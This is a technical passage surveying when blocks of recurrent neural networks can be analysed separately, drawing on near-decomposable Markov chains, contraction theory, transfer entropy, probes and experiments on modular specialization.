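| From 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0 |
| From 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| From 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

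If the chain starts in state 1, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Pair A | Pair A, aggregate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.489 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.482 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| 500 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.504 | 0.503 |

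By step 3, the chain's state probabilities barely depend on which state of pair A it started in. Cutting the link between the pairs, so that state 2 keeps its extra 0.01, would give the first two states probabilities of 0.504 and 0.496. An analyst could therefore study pair A alone with little error at this step. By step 100, the cut chain would still give each of those states a probability of 0.5, far from the true values.

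The last column comes from the aggregate system. Once pair A has evened out, the chain is in state 2 about half the time, so its chance of crossing to pair B is about 0.005 per step. If m_t is the probability of being in pair A, then

```
m_t = 0.995 m_{t−1} + 0.005 (1 − m_{t−1}),   so   m_t = ½ + ½ · 0.99^t
```

This single variable stays within 0.007 of the exact total at every step in the table.

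In *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, Hartfiel (1996) describes the same pattern in the powers of the transition matrix. In the early powers, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical. Later, all the blocks in a column approach multiples of the same matrix.

The pairs are not independent in the long run, because the link leaves pair A with half the probability it would otherwise keep forever. The theory gives a period in which the pairs can be studied separately, and a simple model of their interaction after that. Tifenbach's thesis on such chains bounds the length of this period. If the chance of leaving a group is never more than ε per step, the chain stays there for s steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^s. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this lower bound is 0.37. The true probability here is 0.61, because the chain can leave only from state 2.

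*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the approximation to the largest coupling between groups and to properties of the groups, including how hard each is to split further. Weak links between groups are therefore not enough. Suppose we lower the probability of moving between states 1 and 2 from 0.4 to 0.01. The link to pair B is as weak as before, but the chain now leaves state 2 for pair B as often as for state 1. Pair A no longer settles before the outside link matters, so it is not useful to study pair A separately.

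Trained networks depart from this theory in several ways. Coupling in a Markov chain only moves probability around, because the total is conserved, but the symmetric coupling in the earlier two-unit example made total activity grow without limit. A network also receives new input at every step, so its blocks may never settle. Finally, one variable may not be enough to summarize a block. The LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews had three directions with time constants of about 100 words or more, so a block like it would need at least three variables.

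### Tracking processes as if they were independent

In a Markov chain like the one above, the process is in only one group at a time, whereas each block of a network has its own state at every moment, like cars on a road. Boyen and Koller (2013, first published in 1998) studied such systems in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*. They wanted to monitor processes such as freeway traffic from noisy observations, which means keeping a probability distribution over all possible joint states. Even a few links between the parts are enough to correlate all of them. In one of their examples, every variable depends on every other by the third time slice.

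Their method repeats three operations:

1. Update the distribution with the full model, including the links between parts.
2. Adjust it for the latest observation.
3. Replace it with the distribution that has the same probabilities for each part but no correlations between parts.

The third operation introduces an error at every step. Boyen and Koller showed that randomness in the process shrinks the old errors quickly enough to keep the total bounded. Their bound depends on the mixing rate γ, which is the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions from any two states:

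```
γ = min over states i, k of  Σ_j min( P(j | i), P(j | k) )
```

If γ = 1, the next state does not depend on the current one. If γ = 0, there are two states that have no possible next state in common.

Boyen and Koller measured error by relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. One update of the process multiplies this error by at most 1 − γ. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected error at any time satisfies

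```
expected error ≤ ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ
```

This is the same geometric sum as in the earlier divergence bound, with 1 − γ in place of g. It bounds the error averaged over possible sequences of observations, so the error after an unlikely sequence can be much larger, though it will tend to shrink afterwards.

For parts that interact, Boyen and Koller prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose each part's next state depends on at most r parts, and each part influences at most q, counting itself both times. If every part has a mixing rate of at least γ, the rate for the whole is at least

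```
γ* = (γ / r)^q
```

The rate is divided by the number of incoming links, and the result is raised to the power of the number of outgoing links. Boyen and Koller explain that when a part influences many others, the process is less likely to lose all information about that part's value.

Consider a stored bit that flips with probability δ at each step, which has a mixing rate of 2δ. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

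| Chance of a flip | γ | Bound, no links | Bound, two bits that affect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 |

The values in the last column hold if r = q = 2 and the links leave γ unchanged. For a bit that lasts about 100 steps, the bound is too loose to be useful. The true error may be far smaller. In tests on models of freeway traffic and a water purification plant, Boyen and Koller found only a small loss of accuracy.

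In a follow-up paper, *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, Boyen and Koller (1999) defined what makes an interaction weak. With two parts, the error from dropping the correlations equals the mutual information between them after the update, which is how much knowing one part's state tells us about the other's. Weakly interacting parts create little mutual information in one step. This error is relative to the tracked distribution, but the bound requires the error relative to the true distribution, which is usually unknown. They argue that the two errors should be close when tracking is accurate.

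The same paper also covers parts that interact strongly only occasionally, such as two cars when one makes an emergency stop. The monitor then tracks both parts jointly until the correlation fades, and separates them again. An analyst could treat two blocks the same way if a clamped test showed that their coupling mattered only at certain steps.

The bound does not transfer directly to an ordinary recurrent network, which is deterministic. For a given input, each hidden state has exactly one successor, so the successor distributions of two states with different successors do not overlap, and γ is zero. The method also keeps the links between parts. Each part still responds to the latest distribution of the others, and only the correlations between them are lost. This resembles replacing the connections between two blocks with each other's typical activity, updated at every step, so it does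 not justify studying a block with those inputs removed.

### Contraction in connected networks

Contraction, a condition from control theory, applies to deterministic networks. A system contracts if two runs with the same input but different starting states converge exponentially. If the severed block B contracts, the effect of each signal that leaks in from A also decays, so B's divergence stays bounded as long as the leaks are bounded.

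Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, asked when several contracting networks remain contracting after someone connects them. They were modeling brain areas, which exchange so much feedback that, in their view, one cannot assume near-decomposability. Their networks run in continuous time:

```
τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + W_i φ(x_i) + Σ_j L_ij x_j + u_i(t)
```

Here x_i is the state of network i, τ sets its speed, W_i holds its internal weights and u_i is its input. The matrix L_ij carries activity from network j to network i, outside the nonlinearity.

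Connecting stable networks can make them unstable. Take two units that each decay as dx/dt = −x, and let each receive twice the other's activity. Their sum then grows as e^t. Kozachkov and colleagues use two kinds of connection that avoid this:

- In a hierarchical connection, activity flows only one way, as in block-triangular wiring, and the receiving network still forgets its own past.
- In a negative-feedback connection, the two directions have opposite effects. In the simplest case, L_ij = −L_jiᵀ, so whatever one network adds to the squared distance between two runs, the other removes.

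More generally, each network may contract only when we measure distance in a suitable way, given by a positive definite matrix M_i. The feedback rule is then

```
L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹ B_jiᵀ M_j
```

for any matrices B_ij. Training can change every B_ij freely without losing the guarantee. The combined system also contracts, so it can serve as a single module in a larger one.

Neither rule limits the strength of the connection, so a contracting network can have strongly coupled parts. Suppose two units follow

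```
dx₁/dt = −x₁ + k x₂ + 1
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − k x₁
```

The distance between any two runs shrinks as e^(−t) for every value of k. But the states in which the units settle depend heavily on k:

| Coupling k | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

Cutting the connection when k = 10 would change unit 1 from 0.01 to 1, although the network is exactly as stable as before. In some of their networks, Kozachkov and colleagues trained only the connections between subnetworks and left the weights inside each subnetwork at their random starting values. Everything those networks learned about the task was in the connections between subnetworks, so studying the subnetworks separately would miss it.

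Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, arranged such subnetworks so that they interact through a central one. These networks were more robust to the removal of individual subnetworks. This is useful in engineering, but the subnetworks are not independent, because they still interact through the center.

The negative-feedback rule also requires continuous time. In an ordinary linear update, if two units each keep 90% of their activity and exchange signals with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the state vector grows by about 3% per step, or 18-fold over 100 steps. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) proves that weights that pass its discrete-time tests for contraction also pass the corresponding continuous-time tests. The converse is false, so a network that updates in steps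 should be checked with the discrete-time test.

### What a stable whole implies about its parts

Gokhale and colleagues also worked out what must be true of the parts if the connected network passes a test. One of their tests, which they call S-contraction, is a matrix inequality that a computer can check efficiently. The connected network can pass only if each part passes alone or could be made to pass by feeding a fixed combination of its own outputs back into it. If the connections don't feed any part's outputs back to that part, each part must pass alone for the network to pass.

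The proof takes one step. The test requires a large symmetric matrix to have no positive eigenvalues, and any such matrix keeps this property when we delete the rows and columns belonging to the other parts. The remaining matrix is the one used to test a single part.

For a recurrent matrix W, this means that if W passes, its blocks W_AA and W_BB also pass, with the same guaranteed rate of forgetting. Cutting the connections between the blocks therefore cannot turn a network that passes into one that amplifies errors. The divergence can still be large, as in the table above, and two blocks that pass separately may fail together.

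A network that fails the test may still be stable, and in that case its stability can depend on the coupling. Consider

```
dx₁/dt = 0.5 x₁ + 2 x₂
dx₂/dt = −2 x₁ − 2 x₂
```

Together the two units return to zero, with disturbances fading roughly as e^(−0.75t). On its own, the first unit would grow as e^(0.5t), or 148-fold over ten time units. The test rejects this kind of arrangement because it has to hold for every nonlinearity with slopes between 0 and 1, including one that has leveled off, in which case the second unit stops responding and can no longer keep the first from growing.

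The separation principle in the paper's title covers a similar case. A controller steers a system using its full state, and an observer estimates that state from the system's outputs. Under stated conditions, engineers can design the two separately and connect them, and the system will still return to its resting state exponentially fast, even if the original system is unstable alone and the connected one does not contract. The parts still depend on each other in operation, since the system's state may diverge without the controller.

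Showing that blocks are nearly independent therefore requires weak coupling as well as forgetting. Gokhale and colleagues mention "small-gain" results, which treat the other parts as disturbances. Suppose two linear units, A and B, each keep 90% of their activity and receive 0.05 times the other's. The pair still contracts, but errors shrink by only 5% per step in the slowest direction. If an input holds A at 1, B's error settles at ten times the weight, as in the earlier one-way example, so keeping the error within 0.01 would require a weight of at most 0.001.

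### Memory and forgetting

All of these bounds rely on the network losing information about its past, but many tasks require it to keep some. Suppose a block must retain half of a stored value after T steps in a linear direction. It can then lose only a small fraction per step, and it retains leaks in that direction just as well:

| Steps until half remains | Kept per step | Error from a steady leak of ε | Largest leak for an error of 0.1 |
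|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 15ε | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 145ε | 0.00069 |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 1,443ε | 0.000069 |

If memory lasts ten times as long, the coupling between blocks must be about ten times weaker to keep the error within the same tolerance. Along a direction where activity does not decay, as in an ideal line attractor, the error from a steady leak between blocks has no finite bound unless something else limits the state.

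Kozachkov and colleagues also raise the concern that stability may limit what a network can do, especially when it has to combine information over long periods. They tested their networks on images presented one pixel at a time and set a new record among networks with guaranteed stability. Contracting networks can therefore perform tasks that last for hundreds of steps. But a network that contracts slowly enough to retain early pixels until the end may also retain early leaks between blocks.

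A network can avoid part of the conflict by storing a choice between separate stable states, as the GRUs and LSTMs that Gu and colleagues studied did. In *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits*, Rutishauser, Douglas and Slotine (2011) analyzed circuits whose units compete until one suppresses the rest. When two such circuits excite each other, the winning unit can stay active after the input ends, and its identity is the memory. If the network has several stable patterns, contraction guarantees only that it converges to one of them, so the pattern it reaches can still store the choice.

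A single unit can store a bit this way:

```
b_t = tanh(2 b_{t−1} + leak)
```

Without a leak, the unit has stable states at about +0.96 and −0.96. Near either state, each update shrinks an error to about 17% of its size. A steady leak of 0.01 therefore shifts the stored value by only about 0.001, however long the sequence. Starting from +0.96, the unit stays positive unless the leak is more negative than about −0.53, in which case it switches to the negative state. Rutishauser and colleagues use the same kind of switching to move their circuits from one memory to another when a strong enough signal arrives.

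This protection is weakest before the unit settles into a state. Near zero, each update roughly doubles an error. If the input leaves the unit at 0.005, it would settle at +0.96 without a leak, but a steady leak of −0.02 sends it to the negative state. A leak 27 times smaller than the one needed to erase a settled bit can determine which bit the unit stores. A clamped test that starts from settled states would miss this, so the analyst should also test the steps at which the block first stores its value.

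## Information passing between blocks and the loss of separate roles over time

A bound on the coupling limits how far A can move B's state, but a small movement can still carry a lot of information about A. Information theory measures this information in bits. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and a digit equally likely to be any of the ten gives about 3.3 bits.

### Leakage in one step

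The leakage from A to B is the information that B's next state carries about A's present state, once we know B's present state and the next input:

```
leakage = I(b_{t+1} ; a_t | b_t, x_{t+1})
        = H(b_{t+1} | b_t, x_{t+1}) − H(b_{t+1} | a_t, b_t, x_{t+1})
```

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the quantity before the bar when we know everything after it. Leakage is therefore how much learning A's state reduces our uncertainty about B's next state.

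If A cannot affect B's next state, then b_{t+1} = φ(W_BB b_t + U_B x_{t+1}). Since b_t and x_{t+1} are already known, A's state gives no further information about b_{t+1}, and the leakage is zero. The leakage is also zero if B receives random noise that is unrelated to A.

This measure is a form of transfer entropy, which Schreiber proposed in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2008, first published in 2000) for detecting the direction of influence between two changing systems. Schreiber also recommended conditioning on any known common input, and omitting it can give a false result. Suppose two blocks, A and B, receive an input bit that stays the same at each step with probability 0.9. A stores the latest bit, and B stores whether the number of ones so far is odd. Neither block affects the other, but A's bit helps to predict the next input, and therefore B's next state. The measure therefore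 gives 0.53 bits if it doesn't condition on the input, and zero if it does.

A can influence B even when the measured leakage is zero. If A and B always hold the same bit, and B copies A's bit at every step, then A's state can already be known from B's present state. The leakage is therefore zero, yet flipping A's bit would flip B's. Something similar happened in one of Schreiber's simulations, where each unit in a row of 100 took 18% of its input from one neighbor. The row had settled into a pattern that alternated between two states, and the transfer entropy was zero even though the units were still coupled. As *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains, transfer entropy measures an observed correlation, not a direct effect. The analyst can avoid this problem by setting A's state at random, independently of B's state and the input, before measuring the leakage.

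The number of bits also needs careful interpretation. Suppose that A and B each hold a random bit, and that B's next state records whether the two match. The leakage is one bit, because anyone who knows B's old bit can work out A's from the new one. But B's new state alone reveals nothing about A. *Information Flows?* (2015) analyzes a case with the same property and objects that transfer entropy attributes to one source what two sources determine jointly. This is not a problem for a test of independence, since A does affect B, but one bit of leakage need not leave B with one bit of information about A.

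### Infinite leakage from a tiny coupling

In a network with continuous states and no noise, leakage cannot distinguish a weak coupling from a strong one. Take

```
b_{t+1} = 0.5 b_t + 0.000001 a_t
```

If b_{t+1} = 0.5 b_t + 10^{-6} a_t, anyone who knows b_t and b_{t+1} exactly can recover a_t exactly. Since a_t has infinitely many digits, the information passed from a to b is infinite. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove a general result for systems where one system's next state is a deterministic function of both systems' present states. The transfer entropy from the second system to the first is zero if the second has no effect on the first. It is infinite if, with some positive probability, the first system's present state allows a continuous range of next states.

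A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the leakage in a simulated network is finite, but it may reflect the number format more than the coupling. The analyst therefore has to choose a level of precision, by adding noise or by rounding. Suppose that a_t is a fresh random number at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, and that B receives c·a_t plus noise with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the leakage is ½ log₂(1 + c²/σ²) bits:

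| Coupling c | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Half a bit of leakage means only that the coupling is as strong as the noise. It is natural to set the noise to the tolerance used to define approximate independence. The leakage is then small when A changes B by much less than the tolerance.

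When the coupling between blocks is weak compared with the noise, the leakage shrinks in proportion to the square of the coupling strength. Schreiber found the same pattern in a row of chaotic units whose states he reduced to two values. The transfer entropy was about 0.86 times the square of the coupling strength, so a coupling of 0.1 produced less than 0.01 bits. Leakage can therefore look negligible even when the coupling is too strong to ignore.

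Noise can also hide differences that matter. Bian and Bollt take a number Y, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let X be the fractional part of dY, where d is a whole number. A larger d scrambles Y more thoroughly. If d is 100, knowing Y to within 0.01 gives no information about X. But if we add evenly distributed noise of width 1/300 to X, the result shares 8.2 bits of information with Y whatever the value of d. If we instead round X and Y to a grid of 300 cells, the shared information falls, as expected, from 7.2 bits when d is 2 to 4.9 bits when d is 10. Bian and Bollt propose a general formula for the rounded case, which they checked numerically but did not prove. It assumes that the function never shrinks distances, so it does not cover a weak coupling, which compresses A's activity.

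Rounding can make A appear to leak information to B when A has no effect on B. Suppose the shared input is either 0.26 or 0.34. B stores the input and doubles its state at the next step, while A stores ten times the input. Rounded to one decimal place, B's present state is 0.3 in both cases, but A's is 2.6 or 3.4. A's rounded state therefore predicts whether B's next state will round to 0.5 or 0.7. Keeping b_t exact and rounding only b_{t+1} prevents this false leakage.

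### Small leaks over many steps

Leakage in one step, like the clamped error, can stay small while the total effect grows. Suppose that A holds one value a for the whole sequence, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. B starts at zero and follows

```
b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.01 a + noise
```

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares the leakage in a single step with everything that B's state reveals about A by then:

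| Step | Leakage in that step (bits) | Total information about A in B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 3.33 |

The leakage falls because B's state contains more and more information about A, so each new step adds less. B is accumulating a copy of A's value, although the middle column alone could suggest that the blocks are becoming more independent. If B kept only 90% of its state at each step, the total would level off at about 0.13 bits.

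A test for long sequences should therefore measure leakage over k steps, defined as the information that b_{t+k} carries about a_t given b_t and all the inputs in between. As with any other measure, researchers should state the length it covers.

### What a probe can show

Leakage is hard to estimate for blocks with many units, so researchers often use a probe instead. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a chosen variable, such as the digit shown to A, from B's state.

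*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard inequality to convert a probe's accuracy into bits. If the variable has two equally likely values, a probe that is right 90% of the time shows that the state carries at least 0.53 bits about it, and one that is right 75% of the time shows at least 0.19. These are lower bounds, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a better classifier might succeed on the same state.

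They estimated conditional information by subtracting one such result from another. This is riskier because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, so a weak classifier can make leakage seem larger or smaller than it is.

When a probe accurately decodes A's digit from B, the information may have come from A or from an input that both blocks received. To check, the analyst can cut the weights from A to B and train a new probe on B in the severed network. If the new probe is just as accurate, B did not need A's signals to obtain the information.

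A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the block computes. Béna and Goodman (2021) found that a retrained readout could identify digits extremely well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the hidden state still contained enough of the original image for the readout to learn the task. They therefore inserted a layer of five units between each block and its readout, wide enough to carry the digit's identity but too narrow to carry much else about the image. An untrained network of the same size is a useful control for the same reason.

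A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information it decodes. Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a unit that is strongly related to a variable but has outgoing weights of zero, so removing the unit changes nothing. This can also happen in trained recurrent networks, from which Saha and colleagues removed decodable directions with almost no harm.

Conversely, a signal can change how a unit's output depends on a variable without carrying any information about that variable. Suppose that a ReLU unit receives the sum of M, which is 0 or 1, and an independent signal W. If W is 0, the unit outputs M, but if W is below −1, it outputs 0. Removing W therefore changes how the output depends on M. A block that sets another block's gates could have the same kind of influence without carrying any information about what that block stores.

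### Information that no single block holds

Separate probes can also miss information that two blocks hold jointly. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) aim to trace a chosen variable, the "message," through a network over time. They treat each unit at each step as a separate point, so a unit's memory is a connection to itself one step later. They require that information about the message never vanish from every connection at one step and then reappear.

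Testing each connection separately does not meet this requirement. Let M be a one-bit message and Z an unrelated random bit. One connection carries Z, and another carries a bit that records whether M and Z differ. Neither bit by itself depends on M, but a unit that receives both can recover M exactly.

Testing what each connection adds to all the others combined also fails. If two connections carry Z and two carry the other bit, each connection adds nothing to the other three, because one of those three duplicates it. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover therefore count a connection as carrying information about the message if it adds something to at least one subset of the other connections. They prove that this definition meets their requirement.

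The number of subsets doubles with each added connection, so the full test is impractical in large networks. With only two blocks, it requires just one more probe, trained on both states together. Without that probe, an analyst might find M in neither block and wrongly conclude that the network had forgotten it.

### Does more information mean a larger effect?

In 2021, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether the information measured in a connection predicts the effect of removing it. They used feedforward networks and measured how much information each connection carried about the correct answer and about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. They scored each connection by multiplying the absolute value of its weight by the information in the unit it came from.

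Researchers trained 100 networks, each with three hidden units, on synthetic data and removed the connections one at a time. Removing a connection with a higher score tended to reduce accuracy or bias more, but the score explained less than half of the variation in these effects. Gradually weakening the connections or units that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the correct answer reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2 points.

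The relationship largely disappeared in a network with five hidden layers of six units, trained on images of digits. Correlations were low and not consistently significant. The researchers suggest that removing one connection from a network this size rarely changes the output much. Information measures can therefore help an analyst choose which connections to cut first, but cutting them is a better test of their effect.

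### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman's experiments avoid much of the uncertainty about where information came from. In the main design of their 2025 study, each of two recurrent modules received its own image of a digit, and the two digits were independent. Any information one module had about the other's digit must therefore have passed between them.

As in 2021, which digit the network had to name depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even. With a 0 and a 3, for example, the answer was 3. To balance the task, the network was also trained on the opposite rule, for which the answer was 0. Each module has to share only whether its own digit is odd or even, which is one bit of the 3.3 bits in a digit.

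Each module had 25 units with dense connections among themselves. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. They summarized the wiring with Q, a common measure of structural modularity. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share we would expect if the same units were connected at random. With n units per module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, and random wiring would put half of them inside:

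```
Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))
```

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5:

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Q barely differs between the networks at the bottom of the table, although one of them has 69 times as many cross-connections as another. In this form, Q also doesn't account for how strong the connections are or how much activity passes through them.

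They measured specialization in three ways, each of which scores how strongly a module is linked to a digit:

- Probing: a new network learns to identify the digit from one module's state.
- Ablation: a readout learns to identify the digits from both modules, and the score is how much its performance falls when they mask one module.
- Correlation: the score is how similar a module's states remain when one digit stays the same and the other varies.

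They rescaled each score so that 0 meant no link and 1 meant a perfect link, then subtracted each module's score for B's digit from its score for A's digit. The network's specialization is half the distance between the two modules' differences. Suppose a probe on module A identifies A's digit 91% of the time and B's digit 28%. Since guessing is right 10% of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, a difference of 0.7. If module B's difference is −0.5, the network's specialization is 0.6.

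Even an ideal division of labor would score at most about 0.89 on the probing measure, because a probe can identify the other digit one time in five from a module that encodes whether that digit is odd or even. A score of 0 is ambiguous because it can mean that the probe identifies both digits from each module or neither digit from either module.

All three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. This agrees with the 2021 results from larger modules. A few dozen connections are far more than the modules need to pass a single bit, and the training objective did not discourage them from using those connections to share more information.

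### How specialization changes during a sequence

Béna and Goodman then measured specialization at every time step in networks whose modules received separate images and shared a readout. They tried three kinds of input.

When the images stayed the same throughout, specialization depended mainly on when the modules started to communicate. In networks with many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as communication began and then fell no further. Béna and Goodman suggest that a single exchange was enough because each image was fully available from the start, so later messages added little.

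Adding fresh noise to the images at every step changed this. Each step gave a module new evidence about its digit, and therefore new information to pass on. In densely connected networks, specialization dropped at first and kept falling, especially when the noise was strong.

In the last experiment, both images started as pure noise and the digits appeared at random times, while the modules could always communicate. Specialization followed the inputs:

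| Digits visible | Module 0 | Module 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No specialization | No specialization |
| Only digit 0 | Begins to specialize in digit 0 | Also begins to specialize in digit 0 |
| Both, at first | Digit 0 | Digit 1 |
| Both, later | Specialization declines | Specialization declines |

In networks with more cross-connections, a module with no digit of its own gained information about the other module's digit faster. The modules in these networks also lost their specialization faster once both digits were visible.

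An analyst who measures only at the end of the sequence could conclude that two modules never had separate roles, when they did for the first few steps. One who measures only early on could wrongly conclude that the roles stay separate. The timing of the inputs also matters. If every input is presented at the first step, the analyst may see only a single drop in how separate the roles are, whereas staggered inputs would show roles forming, switching and fading.

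The falling scores in the noisy condition resemble the accumulating leak in the earlier example, and a probe would not distinguish them. But the trained modules had learned to exchange useful evidence, whereas the leak was an accidental effect of a small weight.

### Correlated digits and shared images

Specialization can also be low when modules exchange no information. Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, and found that a strong correlation prevented specialization. The measure accounts for part of this effect. If the modules have no connections, each recognizes its own digit perfectly, and the digits match half the time, a probe can identify the other module's digit with 50% accuracy by repeating the module's own. The probing measure then gives 0.56 instead of 1, even though no information leaks between the modules. When they instead used letters and drew each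 module's letters from a separate set, the modules specialized more strongly.

Showing both images to both modules also lowered specialization substantially. As with any common input, each module could learn about both digits without receiving anything from the other. Specialization therefore depended less on the number of cross-connections and more on the size of the modules. Modules specialized when they were too small to recognize both digits on their own. Two large modules with no cross-connections could each learn the whole task, which would make them independent but not specialized.

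The type of readout also affected specialization, which was lower when each module had its own readout and the more confident one gave the answer than when the modules shared a readout. With separate readouts, one module often made all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labor, with one module deciding and the other supplying context, but their measures do not detect it.

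These networks ran for at most five steps, so the results show that roles can change quickly, but not what happens over hundreds of steps. The task also needs only one shared bit, and Béna and Goodman suggested in 2021 that this might explain why specialization appeared only with so few connections. In the later study, they argue that if a fixed notion of specialization fails in such a simple system, that notion is probably too simple for complex ones. But they acknowledge that the system's simplicity may have kept specialization from emerging.

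### Training groups to share no information

Limiting the connections is an indirect way to keep roles separate. The study *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* instead made shared information part of the training objective:

```
loss = task error + λ_reg · (penalty on large weights) + λ_I · (estimated information shared by the two groups)
```

A second network estimated the shared information by learning to distinguish real pairs of group states from pairs shuffled across time steps and sequences. The researchers alternated between improving this estimate and training the main network to reduce it. They added noise to the states before estimating, to make training more stable. The noise also keeps the true amount of shared information finite.

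In one task, a network had to remember two bits, each of which could be switched on or off by a brief pulse. With the information penalty, each group usually handled one bit. A score from 0 to 1 measured how differently the groups' activity correlated with the two outputs. It averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The difference in task error was not statistically significant, so mixing the two bits across all the units worked about as well as separating them.

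The average hides an unwanted solution, which the study examines in one of the runs where the recurrent weights developed no clear block structure. One group handled both bits, while the other lost most of its connections and carried mainly noise. This satisfies the objective because a group that does nothing shares no information with a working one. An analyst who finds little shared information should therefore check that both groups contribute to the task.

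The researchers also tracked when the separation appeared during training, rather than over the steps of a sequence. They calculated Q separately from the correlations between units and from the recurrent weights, counting stronger links more heavily. In the ten memory runs that developed a clear structure, Q for the correlations rose within the first 300 training steps, while Q for the weights increased more gradually. The same order appeared across 20 runs of a second task, in which a GRU had to separate two chaotic signals added together.

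This suggests that the network first changed what its groups did and only later reduced the connections between them. The penalty on large weights seems to drive the later change. When the researchers removed this penalty from the second task, Q for the correlations stayed at about 0.38, but Q for the weights fell from 0.088 to 0.013. If the two groups had similar total weight, this means about 49% of the recurrent weight still ran between them.

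Activity can therefore look clearly separated even when the wiring is almost completely mixed. The connections between groups may cancel one another or carry little activity on the inputs tested, and other inputs could change that. The study compared correlations and weights, which cannot show whether the groups affect each other. Cutting the connections between them, or changing one group's state and tracking the other's, would show this.
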